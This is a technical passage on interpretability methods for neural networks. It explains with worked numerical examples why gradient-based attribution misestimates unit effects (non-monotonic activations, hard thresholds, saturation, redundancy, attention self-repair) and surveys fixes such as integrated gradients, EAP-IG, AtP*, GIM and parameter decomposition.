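SiLU(x) is x multiplied by the sigmoid 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which lies between 0 and 1, so we can think of it as a signal passing through a gate that the signal itself controls. At x = −2 the sigmoid is 0.119, so the output is −0.24. Since SiLU(0) = 0, the true change in output when the input goes from 0 to −2 is also −0.24.

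The ordinary score has the wrong sign at x = −2 because SiLU isn't monotonic. As x rises from a large negative value, the output falls to a minimum of about −0.28 near x = −1.3, then rises. At −2 the slope is −0.091, so the score is −2 × −0.091 = +0.18. If we freeze the sigmoid at 0.119, the slope is 0.119 and the score is −2 × 0.119 = −0.24, which is exact.

Freezing the sigmoid in SiLU always gives the exact answer for a change to zero, because the SiLU curve passes through the origin and the frozen sigmoid is the slope of the straight line from there to the current point. When the reference input is zero, DeepLIFT also replaces the gradient of a ReLU with the slope of the line from the origin. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, has the same form as SiLU but a different smooth gate, which we can freeze too.

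The answer changes again if we remove only part of the input. Suppose one unit contributes −0.2 of the −2. Without it the input is −1.8 and the output is −0.255, so removing the unit lowers the output by 0.017. The ordinary score is −0.2 × −0.091 = +0.018, which is nearly right. The frozen score is −0.2 × 0.119 = −0.024, which has the wrong sign because it uses the slope of the line to the origin. That slope gives the effect of removing the whole input, but the effect of a small change depends on the slope of the curve near −2.

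A gated MLP combines both problems. The neuron in the first section had g = 2 and u = 3, and its activation was SiLU(2) × 3 = 5.28. If g and u both come from the stream without a bias, the ordinary scores of all the stream's entries add up to 11.83, with 6.54 through g and 5.28 through u. Freezing the sigmoid reduces the part through g to 5.28, for a total of 10.57. Halving then brings the total to the neuron's activation, 5.28, so conservation requires both corrections.

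Arora and colleagues compared these corrected scores with integrated gradients on the subject-verb task in Llama 3.1 8B. The corrected scores found better circuits in almost every setting, whether the baseline was a contrasting sentence or zero, and needed one backward pass instead of ten. They brought no improvement for sparse features of the residual stream. The corrected method also froze attention and normalisation, so the comparison supports the combination but doesn't show how much freezing the activation function contributed.

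### Hard thresholds

A ReLU is a gate that is either on or off, and it passes no gradient back when it is off. Suppose one sender contributes 0.9 to a ReLU's input and another contributes −1, for a total of −0.1. Both senders score zero, yet removing the second would raise the input to 0.9 and switch the ReLU on.

*DifFRACT* avoids this by explaining a feature's input instead of its output. The two senders then score 0.9 and −1, which add up to −0.1 whether or not the feature is active. A researcher can therefore see what keeps a feature off, but the scores don't show what the rest of the network would do if the feature were on.

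Another option is to make the gate less abrupt in the backward pass. *Playing the Network Backward* describes backpropagation as a game in which, at each ReLU, a player either stops or continues towards the input. The ordinary gradient corresponds to continuing whenever the ReLU's input is positive. In one variation, the player continues with a probability that rises smoothly with the input. With noise of standard deviation 1 added to the input, this probability is 0.46 at an input of −0.1, 0.54 at 0.1 and 0.98 at 2.1. The second sender then scores −1 × 0.46 = −0.46, while removing it would raise the output by 0.9. This score is better than zero, but it uses the gradient of a ReLU with a noisy input, so it no longer exactly describes the network that ran.

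Some sparse autoencoders and transcoders use a *JumpReLU*, which passes its input unchanged above a threshold and outputs zero below it. With a threshold of 2, lowering the input from 2.1 to 1.9 reduces the output from 2.1 to zero, but the gradient at 2.1 is 1, so it predicts a fall of only 0.2. Raising the input from 1.9 to 2.1 increases the output by 2.1, but the gradient at 1.9 is zero, so it predicts no change.

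The jump makes this error worse than the one at an ordinary ReLU. A ReLU's slope is always 0 or 1, so the gradient's prediction is never wrong by more than the change in the input. With a JumpReLU, the error can be almost as large as the threshold even if the change is tiny.

The score is still correct for the whole input, because setting the input to zero lowers the output by 2.1 × 1 = 2.1. It can be wrong for individual senders when several contribute to the input. If one supplies 1.9 and another 0.2, their scores are 1.9 and 0.2, which add up to the output, yet removing either one switches the feature off and lowers the output by the full 2.1. An edge can therefore look negligible in a graph and still be necessary. Researchers can check for this by comparing each edge with the feature's margin above the threshold, here 0.1, since removing any edge larger than the margin turns the feature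 off.

### Straight-through gradients

Hard thresholds also cause problems in training. If a slight change to a parameter doesn't change the output, the gradient is zero and training can't adjust that parameter. A common remedy is the *straight-through gradient*, which keeps the hard function in the forward pass but uses an invented slope in the backward pass. A stop-gradient does the reverse, removing a slope that exists.

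In their 2026 work on weight matrices, Bushnaq and colleagues limit certain trained values to the range from 0 to 1. A value that training pushes below 0 would otherwise have no gradient and could stay there for good, so their backward pass lets through one hundredth of the gradient when that gradient would push the value back up. An earlier version of the method gave the limiting function a real slope of 0.01 below 0. This produced slightly negative values in the forward pass, which made training unstable.

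An invented slope can make training work without estimating the effect of any change to the network. Suppose a JumpReLU has a threshold of 2 and an input of 1, and the backward pass uses a slope of 1. A sender that contributes 0.5 to the input then scores 0.5, although the output is zero with or without it. Freezing a sigmoid also changes only the backward pass, but the frozen slope is the slope of a line between two points on the real curve, so it is correct for a change from one point to the other.

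### From gradient scores to learned masks

Errors in the scores do more damage when the scores also determine what the units are. This was the case in *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, a method that Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, developed for splitting a network's weights into components. The components have to add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. For each input, training goes through three steps:

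1. Score every component by multiplying its weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights.
2. Add up only the k highest-scoring components and run the network with the result.
3. Adjust the components so that this run gives the same output as the original network.

If a component that the network needs gets a low gradient score, the second step leaves it out. The third step then adjusts the remaining components until they perform its function, so an error in the scores becomes an error in the decomposition.

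Braun and colleagues noted that gradient scores are only first-order approximations and become unreliable when slopes are small, for example at a softmax that puts nearly all its weight on one token. They thought this might be one reason their method needed so much tuning. They suggested integrated gradients or a learned mask for each component on each input as possible remedies.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) used learned masks. They replaced the earlier method because its gradient scores were poor, every component took as much memory as the whole network, and the researcher had to choose k without knowing how many components an input needs. Their new method splits each weight matrix into the same kind of pieces as in the princess example and tests directly whether the network needs each one.

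They compared the two methods on toy networks whose correct decomposition they knew. In the two versions of a network that squeezes many inputs through a narrow layer, the earlier method had recovered pieces about 10 per cent too small, while the new method got their size right to within about 1 per cent. When they inserted an extra matrix that leaves its input unchanged, the earlier method failed but the new one still found the right pieces.

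In a third network, 50 neurons compute 100 functions. The earlier method split the output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function, while the new method found 50 pieces that act together as one. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey believe the earlier split was wrong, but they blame a poor choice of k rather than the gradient. The two methods differ in several ways, so these results support the new method as a whole but don't show how much the gradient scores contributed to the earlier method's problems.

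### How training sets causal importance

The new method gives each piece a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1 on each input. Training multiplies the piece by a random mask:

mask = g + (1 − g) × r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1

A piece with g = 1 always has a mask of 1 and stays intact. If g = 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, so the piece may shrink by any amount or vanish. If g = 0.25 and r = 0.4, the mask is 0.55.

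The training loss penalises any difference between the masked network's output and the original output, and it also penalises every g above zero. The first penalty keeps g high for pieces that the output depends on, and the second pushes g down wherever ablation does no harm. Measuring each g directly would take too many runs, so a second network learns to predict the values from the activations.

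The random masks make the test stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. If one piece adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5. Random masks often shrink the two by different amounts, so training has to mark both as important.

Causal importance still depends on the researcher's choices. In the OR network from the first section, the output is the smaller of 1 and A + B. When both units are 1, the output stays at 1 under every allowed mask as long as the two importances add up to at least 1. The penalty on each importance g is gᵖ, so the exponent p determines which solution has the lowest total penalty. For this same network, p = 0.5 gives one unit an importance of 1 and the other 0, while p = 2 gives each unit 0.5.

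*Causal* is also a strong word for it. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which extended the method to transformers, keeps the term but cautions that ablations are not truly causal, because the parts of a model interact. It also found a problem with the original predictor, which used a separate small network for each piece. If "bank" occurs twice in a text, such a network would have to give a piece the same importance both times, even if the second occurrence matters more to the output.

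The 2026 version by Bushnaq and colleagues, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), predicts the importances with one shared transformer that takes in the activations from every layer and position. It trains on masks chosen to do as much damage as possible as well as random ones. They applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters and split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were in use, and the model needed 205 on average at each token position. The gate on each edge is the output of the shared transformer, which nobody has explained. That transformer has roughly 400 million weights in its layers, about six times as many as the whole language model.

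### Causal importance in the edge score

In VPD's edge score, causal importance is the factor for whether the network needs the sender:

edge score = stopped gradient × sender's activation × sender's causal importance

If the sender's activation is 2 and the gradient of the receiver with respect to that activation is 3, the score is 6 when the causal importance is 1 and 0 when the causal importance is 0.

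The last factor removes edges from the many unnecessary pieces that still respond to the input. The model has more pieces than independent directions in its activations, so the directions they read overlap, and a piece often picks up some of another piece's signal. It then has an activation and usually a gradient, even if later parts of the network suppress its effect. Activation times gradient alone would give such a piece edges to many receivers.

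The 2025 method stopped using gradients to decide which pieces matter, and VPD still leaves that decision to the masks. But a mask on a piece doesn't show which other pieces receive its signal, so VPD returns to gradients for the edges. The VPD paper acknowledges that this reduces a possibly complicated interaction to one number that holds only near the current input. The problem is greatest where an edge passes through MLP neurons or attention heads, because they are nonlinear, while the connections into them are almost linear.

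When causal importance is exactly 0 or 1, gating sets some edge scores to zero and leaves the other gradient estimates unchanged. Values in between are harder to interpret. If the sender in the example has an importance of 0.5, its edge scores 3. That importance means the network tolerates shrinking the sender to half its size, but the best first-order estimate of how much removing the sender would change the receiver is still 6. We can use the importance factor to decide which edges to draw, but we should leave it out when predicting the effect of cutting an edge.

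The filter also applies to the whole sender rather than to each edge. If the output needs a piece for its effect on one receiver, all of that piece's edges have an importance of 1, including those to receivers where its signal makes no difference. The trained importances also aren't specific to one prediction, since training tries to preserve the model's output at every position. To explain the word "her" after "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and trained new importances to preserve only that prediction. This left 150 pieces when they included random and damaging masks, and six when they used only the importances themselves as masks.

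Causal importance is never greater than 1, so it can lower the size of a score but can't raise it. The filter can therefore remove an edge that the gradient overrated but can't recover one that the gradient missed. In the OR network with an exponent of 0.5, for example, training gives one of the two units an importance of 1, but the slope with respect to that unit is still zero, and so is its edge score.

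## Saturation: when the local slope misses a large effect

A unit is *saturated* when small changes to its activation don't change the output, but removing the unit would. The slope of the metric at that unit is zero, so the unit scores zero even when the output depends on it heavily. For example, the metric min(a, 1) rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. At a = 3 the slope is 0, so the score is 0, but setting a to zero lowers the metric by 1.

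### Averaging the slope

The slope of min(a, 1) is 1 over the first third of the way from 0 to 3 and 0 over the rest. Its average is therefore 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the cost of removing the unit. The same works for any continuous curve made of smooth pieces, because adding up the slope over an interval gives the total change:

m(a) − m(b) = (a − b) × average of ∂m/∂a between b and a

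The activation-times-gradient score uses the slope at a instead of this average. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same capped function as an example and turns the formula into a method called *integrated gradients*. The method moves all of a network's inputs together in a straight line from their baselines to their actual values, and each input's score is its change times its average gradient along the way. The scores add up to the change in the metric, so the method satisfies conservation.

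In practice, a computer averages the gradient over a limited number of points. With five points, at a = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the slope is 1 only at the first, so the estimate is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. Fifty points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to get within 5 per cent, and up to 1,000 for a translation network.

Averaging the slope along the path helps only if the path passes through states where the unit isn't saturated, and it may not when several units move together. Suppose the cap is itself a unit, c = 1, with a baseline of zero, so that the metric is min(a, c). If a = 3, a is three times as large as c all along the path, so the metric always equals c and the slope in a is always zero. The unit a therefore scores 0, although removing it would lower the metric by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case and note that another rule would give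 each input half the credit. They call the preference for either rule "somewhat subjective", but 0 is wrong as a prediction of the effect of removing a.

### Two flat regions in language models

The first is the KL-divergence problem that Syed and colleagues avoided, in which every gradient is zero in the unmodified run. Suppose there are two possible next tokens and one unit supplies the whole difference of 2 between their logits. The probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and removing the unit makes them equal, for a KL divergence of 0.33. The slope of the divergence with respect to the logit difference is 0 when the difference is 2 and −0.38 when it is 0. Multiplying the average slope over that range, −0.164, by the change of −2 gives the correct 0.33.

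The second is the softmax in an attention head. Suppose the current query gives the first of two tokens an attention score 8 higher than the second, so the first has a weight of 0.9997. If the tokens' values are 1 and 5, the head's output is about 1. The query from a contrasting prompt gives both tokens the same score, which makes the output 3. Patching in that query raises the output by 2.0, but the slope at the original scores predicts a rise of only 0.01.

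### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia-12B with a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country, patching in activations from a prompt about Beijing. The method ranked many important units far too low. Many of these were queries and keys whose replacement would have greatly changed the attention weights.

Their method, AtP*, computes the softmax exactly and uses gradients only for what comes after it. For queries, the correction has four steps:

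1. Run the network on the contrasting prompt and save the queries.
2. Run it on the original prompt, save the keys and attention weights, and compute the gradient of the metric with respect to each weight.
3. Combine the saved queries with the original keys to get the attention weights that each patch would produce.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by its gradient and add the products.

In the example, the first weight falls by 0.4997 and the second rises by the same amount. If the metric is the head's output, the gradients are 1 and 5, and the estimate is 0.4997 × (5 − 1) = 2.0.

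Keys take more work because many later tokens attend to the same key, and changing one key alters every weight in each of those softmaxes. Recomputing all these weights for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. AtP* avoids this by using the fact that changing one token's score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a patch cuts the first to 0.2, the others must be 0.48 and 0.32. With this shortcut, the time grows with the square of the length, as it does for attention itself. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

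In the Barcelona test, the correction removed most of the serious underestimates among attention units. But it deals only with the softmax that a query or key feeds directly. An early neuron can also act through a saturated softmax many layers later, and for that path AtP* still uses the ordinary gradient.

Errors from later layers seem to be common. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the curvature of the metric as a function of a neuron's input with the curvature of the neuron's activation function. The two differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, worse than making no correction.

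### EAP-IG

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combined integrated gradients with edge attribution patching (EAP) in a method called EAP-IG. The method blends the token embeddings of the contrasting and original prompts, moving towards the original in five equal steps. At each step the network runs on the blend, and a backward pass gives the gradient at every receiver's input. An edge's score is the difference in the sender's activation between the two prompts, multiplied by the average of the five gradients at the receiver's input. Scoring all edges takes five backward passes, compared with one for EAP. The method also makes KL divergence usable as a metric, because the blended runs give different outputs from the original run.

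They built circuits of up to 2,000 edges for six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task. For subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP too low. When the task was to name the country for a given capital, the faithfulness of EAP-IG's circuits was higher by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. But on the Mary-and-John task, with the logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

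EAP-IG improved on EAP because it was better at picking out the 50 or so most important edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Its errors were about as large as EAP's, and over all edges its ranking agreed less well with exact patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still gives near-zero gradients as the reason for using EAP-IG instead of EAP.

Three steps gave about the same faithfulness as five or fifty, and averaging just the gradients from the two unblended prompts did as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. For min(a, 1) between 0 and 3, that two-point average gives 1.5, which is too high but not zero. Most of the benefit probably comes from taking at least one gradient outside the flat region.

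### Interpolating the input or a layer

In their work on sparse features, Marks and colleagues interpolated the activations of one layer at a time and left the earlier layers on the original prompt. Each layer therefore needs its own runs. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP blocks, so five steps per block take 120 backward passes, compared with five for EAP-IG. Hanna and colleagues found the two methods about equally faithful. A third variant, from the code of Miller and colleagues, interpolates all units at once. It did worse than EAP-IG on every task except Mary-and-John.

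The slower method has a clearer meaning. It moves the units of the chosen layer in a straight line, so with enough steps their scores add up to the effect of replacing that layer's output. If the embeddings move in a straight line instead, later units generally don't, and their scores may not add up to that effect. For example, suppose an input x goes from 0 to 1, a unit is h = 3x², and the metric is min(h, 1). The metric's slope in h is 1 until x reaches about 0.577 and 0 after that. Averaging the slope over equal steps of x gives h a score of 3 × 0.577 = 1.73, although removing h lowers the metric by only 1.

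*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) scores an internal unit by integrating the slope along the curve that the unit actually follows. This weights each slope by how fast the unit is changing at that point, which gives exactly 1 here. Steering attribution, described earlier, uses the same weighting, but EAP-IG doesn't.

### A separate path for each unit

To estimate the effect of patching one unit alone, we have to change only that unit's activation. Zhang and Wang did this for single attention heads. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, averaging over ten steps cut the error for the five most important heads from 18 to 3 per cent of the range of true effects. They estimate that the same procedure would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more. Averaging saves compute only when each pass gives estimates for many units, because patching one head exactly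 takes a single forward pass, while estimating its effect by averaging takes ten backward passes.

Their remedy adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, computed through the whole network. By their count this takes two backward passes per head, so it takes more compute than patching that head. A single step can't help where the function is completely flat, since min(a, 1) has neither slope nor curvature at a = 3. In the softmax example, a single step raises the estimate only from 0.01 to 0.05, while the true effect is 2.0. Splitting the path into several steps avoids this problem for the same reason that averaging does.

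Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the compute for exact patches instead. They patch a small sample of neurons, shift all the untested estimates by the sample's median error, and use the remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when they used the same amount of time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. It was also lower than with integrated gradients computed for each neuron separately. But a single shift corrects only the typical error. A saturated neuron with a large effect still has an estimate near zero, so the method finds it only if it happens to be in the sample.

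### EAP-GP

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) objected that the straight path in EAP-IG still passes through flat regions. For one edge in the Mary-and-John task, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path.

EAP-GP chooses its path one step at a time, starting from the original activations. At each step, it measures the squared distance between the current output and the output on the contrasting prompt, then moves the activations in the direction that reduces this distance fastest. Finding that direction takes an extra forward and backward pass per step, so five steps need about ten backward passes. The table gives each method's running time in seconds and the faithfulness of its circuits in GPT-2 small with 97.5 per cent of the edges removed.

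| Method | Mary-and-John | Time | Later year | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 | 96.3% | 11.7 |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 | 97.6% | 44.3 |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 | 99.8% | 210.7 |

The gain on the first task is large, and EAP-IG probably would not have matched it with more steps, since Hanna and colleagues saw little change beyond three. The explanation is less convincing, because flat stretches cause error only when there are so few steps that most of them fall in the flat part. Two thirds of the path for min(a, 1) is flat, and the average is still exact.

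It is also unclear what an EAP-GP score estimates. On a curved path, scores are guaranteed to add up to the change in the metric only if each gradient is multiplied by the unit's movement at that step. EAP-GP instead multiplies the plain average of the gradients by the unit's total difference between the two prompts, so its scores may not add up. Its steps have a fixed length and follow the output, so the update rule doesn't guarantee that the path ends at the contrasting activations. Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse, which Zhang, Dong and colleagues attribute partly to unstable gradients near the end of the path.

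### Objections to averaging

A blend of two token embeddings is not a token, so the network is run on inputs unlike any in its training. How much does its behaviour there matter? For a single unit it doesn't, because any rise and fall between the two ends cancels out. With several units it can move credit from one to another. Take two units that are always either 0 or 1 on real inputs, and the metric

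m = A + B + 12(A − B) × A × B × (1 − A) × (1 − B)

The last term is zero on every real input, so the metric equals A + B on those inputs. But along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the term adds 0.4 to A's score and subtracts 0.4 from B's, giving 1.4 and 0.6.

Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar worry about methods that switch inputs on one at a time, since some combinations may be very unlike anything in training. They defend the straight line as the simplest path, and as the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved that integrated gradients is the only method in a certain class that satisfies any of four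 sets of requirements. These proofs support integrated gradients as a way of dividing credit, but they don't show that it predicts the effect of removing a unit, and in the min(a, c) example it doesn't. A better defence for language models is that the two prompts are usually closely matched, so the blends may not be far from either. Hanna and colleagues suggest this as one reason so few steps are enough.

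Averaging over a few points may also be inaccurate, because gradients in a deep network can change sharply over short distances. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking whether the scores add up to the change in the metric and adding steps if they don't. But more steps don't always help. On the Mary-and-John task in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang's error for single heads was 22.3 per cent without averaging, 17.3 per cent with ten steps and 18.8 per cent with about forty. An exact average along a head's own path would have no error, so much of the remaining error must come from something other than the number of steps.

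The result also depends on the baseline. For min(a, 1) at a = 3, the averaged score is 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with any baseline of 1 or more. If the unit is also saturated on the contrasting prompt, averaging won't reveal its effect. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that we always assign blame by comparison with the absence of a cause, and they recommend a baseline that carries no signal, such as a black image. Few contrasting prompts are that neutral. *Beyond Patching* adds that suitable prompt pairs are easy to construct for template sentences but much harder for natural text or multi-step behaviour.

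### Changing the backward rules instead

Averaging runs the ordinary backward pass at several points. The alternative is to run a single backward pass at the original input, using different slopes for the nonlinear parts. DeepLIFT uses the slope between the baseline and the input. For min(a, 1) at a = 3 with a baseline of 0, this slope is (1 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1/3, so the score is again 3 × 1/3 = 1. Relevance patching, from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, also changes the backward rules.

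Sundararajan and colleagues object that such scores depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. They give two networks with the same output for every input:

first network: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

second network: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with baselines of zero, both networks output 1. Integrated gradients gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 in the first but 2 and −1 in the second. Removing an input has the same effect in both networks, so at least one of DeepLIFT's answers must be wrong as an estimate of that effect. But integrated gradients is wrong in both, because removing x₁ lowers the output by 1 and removing x₂ raises it by 1.

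Zhang and Wang compared the two approaches on language models. GIM, a method from Edin and colleagues that changes the backward rules, estimated the effects of single heads less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, the errors were 55 per cent for GIM, 18 per cent for attribution patching and 3 per cent for ten-step averaging. Zhang and Wang point out that GIM has a different goal, which is to find faithful circuits of edges. GIM's half rule may also contribute to its errors, because it undercounts units that supply only a small part of each factor.

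## Redundancy and cancellation: when parts hide each other's effects

When two units are redundant, each can have a score of zero and an ablation effect of zero, so ablating them one at a time doesn't expose the error. A single saturated unit also has a score of zero, but ablating it changes the output. In the OR network from the first section, the metric is min(1, a + b) and both units are 1. Each unit has a slope of zero, and ablating either one leaves the metric at 1, but ablating both lowers it to 0.

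Averaging the slope helps only if the two units move together. If a rises from 0 to 1 while b stays at 1, the sum never drops below the cap, so the average slope is zero. If both rise from 0 to 1 together, the slope is 1 until they reach 0.5 and 0 after that. Each unit then scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the metric.

| Measurement | One saturated unit: min(a, 1), a = 3 | Redundant pair: min(1, a + b), a = b = 1 |
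|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient for a | 0 | 0 |
| Average slope times activation, moving a alone | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in the metric when we remove a | 1 | 0 |
| Average slope times activation for a, moving both | – | 0.5 |
| Fall in the metric when we remove both | – | 1 |

Researchers usually check gradient scores by ablating one unit at a time. In the second column, the plain gradient agrees perfectly with these ablations. This agreement shows that the score predicts the effect of removing one unit while the rest stay in place, but a score of zero doesn't show that the unit contributes nothing.

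### The firing squad

Edin and colleagues explain the problem with an analogy from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would have been fatal on its own. The prisoner would still have died if only one of the soldiers had not fired, so when we consider each soldier separately, neither seems responsible.

Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that the term usually refers to causes that aren't necessary for the effects they contribute to. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* warns that interpretability research can miss such causes, because most of its methods count something as a cause only if the output would have differed without it.

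The right answer depends on our goal. If we want to delete one unit and keep the behaviour, it is zero. If we want to disable the behaviour, we need to know that removing both units lowers the output by 1. The 0.5 only divides the credit between the two units.

The same choice arises for circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs only one input of each OR gate. A researcher looking for a small faithful circuit will therefore tend to leave out one of two redundant parts and have no reason to notice that it is missing.

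Testing every combination is rarely practical. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. To avoid testing them all, Yan, Wei and colleagues use "soft" interventions to search for important sets of heads and neurons in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*. Gradient methods have to change the backward pass, or the state in which they take the gradient, to estimate joint effects.

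### Attention self-repair

Edin and colleagues found an OR-like structure inside attention. Suppose a head gives three tokens attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If we lower the first token's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output falls only if we lower both scores, because the weight then moves to the third token. Edin and colleagues call this *attention self-repair*.

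The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Write s for the attention weights and g for the slope of the metric with respect to each weight. A small rise in token j's score raises its own weight at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and lowers every other weight at the rate sⱼsₖ. By the chain rule,

slope in score j = gⱼ × sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) − sum over other tokens k of gₖ × sⱼsₖ

The weights sum to 1, so 1 − sⱼ is the total of the other weights, and the expression becomes

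slope in score j = sⱼ × sum over other tokens k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

A token k adds to this sum only if it has a noticeable weight and its slope differs from token j's. If the metric is the head's output, the slopes g are the values. The metric's slope with respect to the first score is then 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0, although its slope with respect to the first weight is 1.

This is easy to confuse with the saturated softmax of the previous section. In that case, patching one query changed the output a great deal, and recomputing the softmax exactly revealed the effect. Here, recomputing the softmax after changing one token's key would correctly show almost no effect, because the other token makes up for the change.

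### Softening the softmax in the backward pass

GIM, the method of Edin and colleagues, addresses this with a *temperature-adjusted softmax gradient*. A softmax divides its scores by a temperature before exponentiating them, and a higher temperature makes the weights more even. GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2 and uses them to compute the gradient. Tokens with tiny weights get larger ones in this calculation, so their differing values have more effect on the gradient.

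This can't help if the third weight is exactly zero, but softmax weights are never exactly zero. For example, attention scores of 5, 5 and 0 give weights of about 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003. The table compares the effect of setting scores to zero with the estimates from score times slope.

| | First score alone | First two scores together |
|---|---|---|
| True fall in the output | 0.0033 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.0084 | 0.017 |
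| Temperature 2 | 0.095 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 3 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The true joint effect is 100 times the single one. Raising the temperature moves the estimate toward the joint effect and away from the single effect, but the formula doesn't ensure that it stops at the right value. At a very high temperature, the estimate for both scores approaches 1.11, which is more than the head's entire output. Edin and colleagues chose a temperature of 2 based on results for one model on two datasets. They later found that the best temperature varies with the model and dataset, and that very high temperatures make the scores worse.

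### How often it happens

To look for attention self-repair in real models, Edin and colleagues ranked all attention weights by weight times slope and kept the sets of weights that included one from the top 1 per cent. From these, they selected the sets where at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and all such tokens had nearly the same slope (a standard deviation below a tenth of the mean). They found such sets in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

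In these cases, ablating the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. The temperature-adjusted gradient also came closer to the joint effect than the ordinary gradient did. These results confirm that the mechanism works in real models as the derivation predicts. The counts are less informative because they depend on thresholds that Edin and colleagues chose only to get a countable set of examples, and because a case can count as self-repair without mattering much to the answer.

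Testing GIM without its temperature adjustment is a better way to judge how much attention self-repair matters in practice. Edin and colleagues scored input tokens with and without the adjustment on the same 30 combinations of model and dataset that they used to test the half rule. Without the adjustment, removing the top-scoring tokens lowered the output by less in 17 combinations and by more in 9. Keeping only the top-scoring tokens preserved the output less well in 20 combinations and better in 9. The half rule improved both measures in all 30. Attention self-repair is common, but correcting for it seems to improve token rankings only modestly.

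Edin and colleagues themselves argue that a gradient should estimate the joint effect only if the change we have in mind would alter several interacting attention scores. In the example, suppose one unit in the query supplies both scores of 5. Removing it sets both scores to zero and lowers the output by 0.33, so the joint estimate is better. A unit in the first token's key affects only the first score. Removing that unit lowers the output by 0.0033, so the estimate at temperature 2 is nearly 30 times too high.

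It is hard to know which later attention scores a unit in an early layer will alter. GIM treats every change as affecting all the interacting scores, an assumption that Edin and colleagues call naive. This may be one reason GIM did badly in Zhang and Wang's test, which used the effects of ablating single heads as the standard.

### Backups that are not yet active

In the OR network, both units do the same job at the same time. In other cases, the second unit has no effect until the first is removed. For example, if the metric is max(p, b) with p = 1 and b = 0.9, the metric equals p, so its gradient with respect to b is zero and removing b changes nothing. Removing p lowers the metric only to 0.9, because the metric then equals b.

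A third unit, c, also has an activation of 0.9 but has no connection to the metric. Its activation, gradient and ablation effect are the same as b's. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that no score built from these three measurements can tell a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. Raising all the units from zero in proportion doesn't separate b from c either, because p is always larger than b, so b's average slope is still zero. The difference appears only after we remove p, when ablating b lowers the metric by 0.9 and ablating c has no effect.

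GPT-2 small has backups of roughly this kind in the circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Three *name-mover* heads write "Mary" to the output. When Gong and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

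Their method, *conditional co-ablation*, ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. They scored each method by how often it ranked one of the eight backups above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup, so guessing would score 0.5.

| State of the model | Score | Chance of ranking a backup higher |
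|---|---|---|
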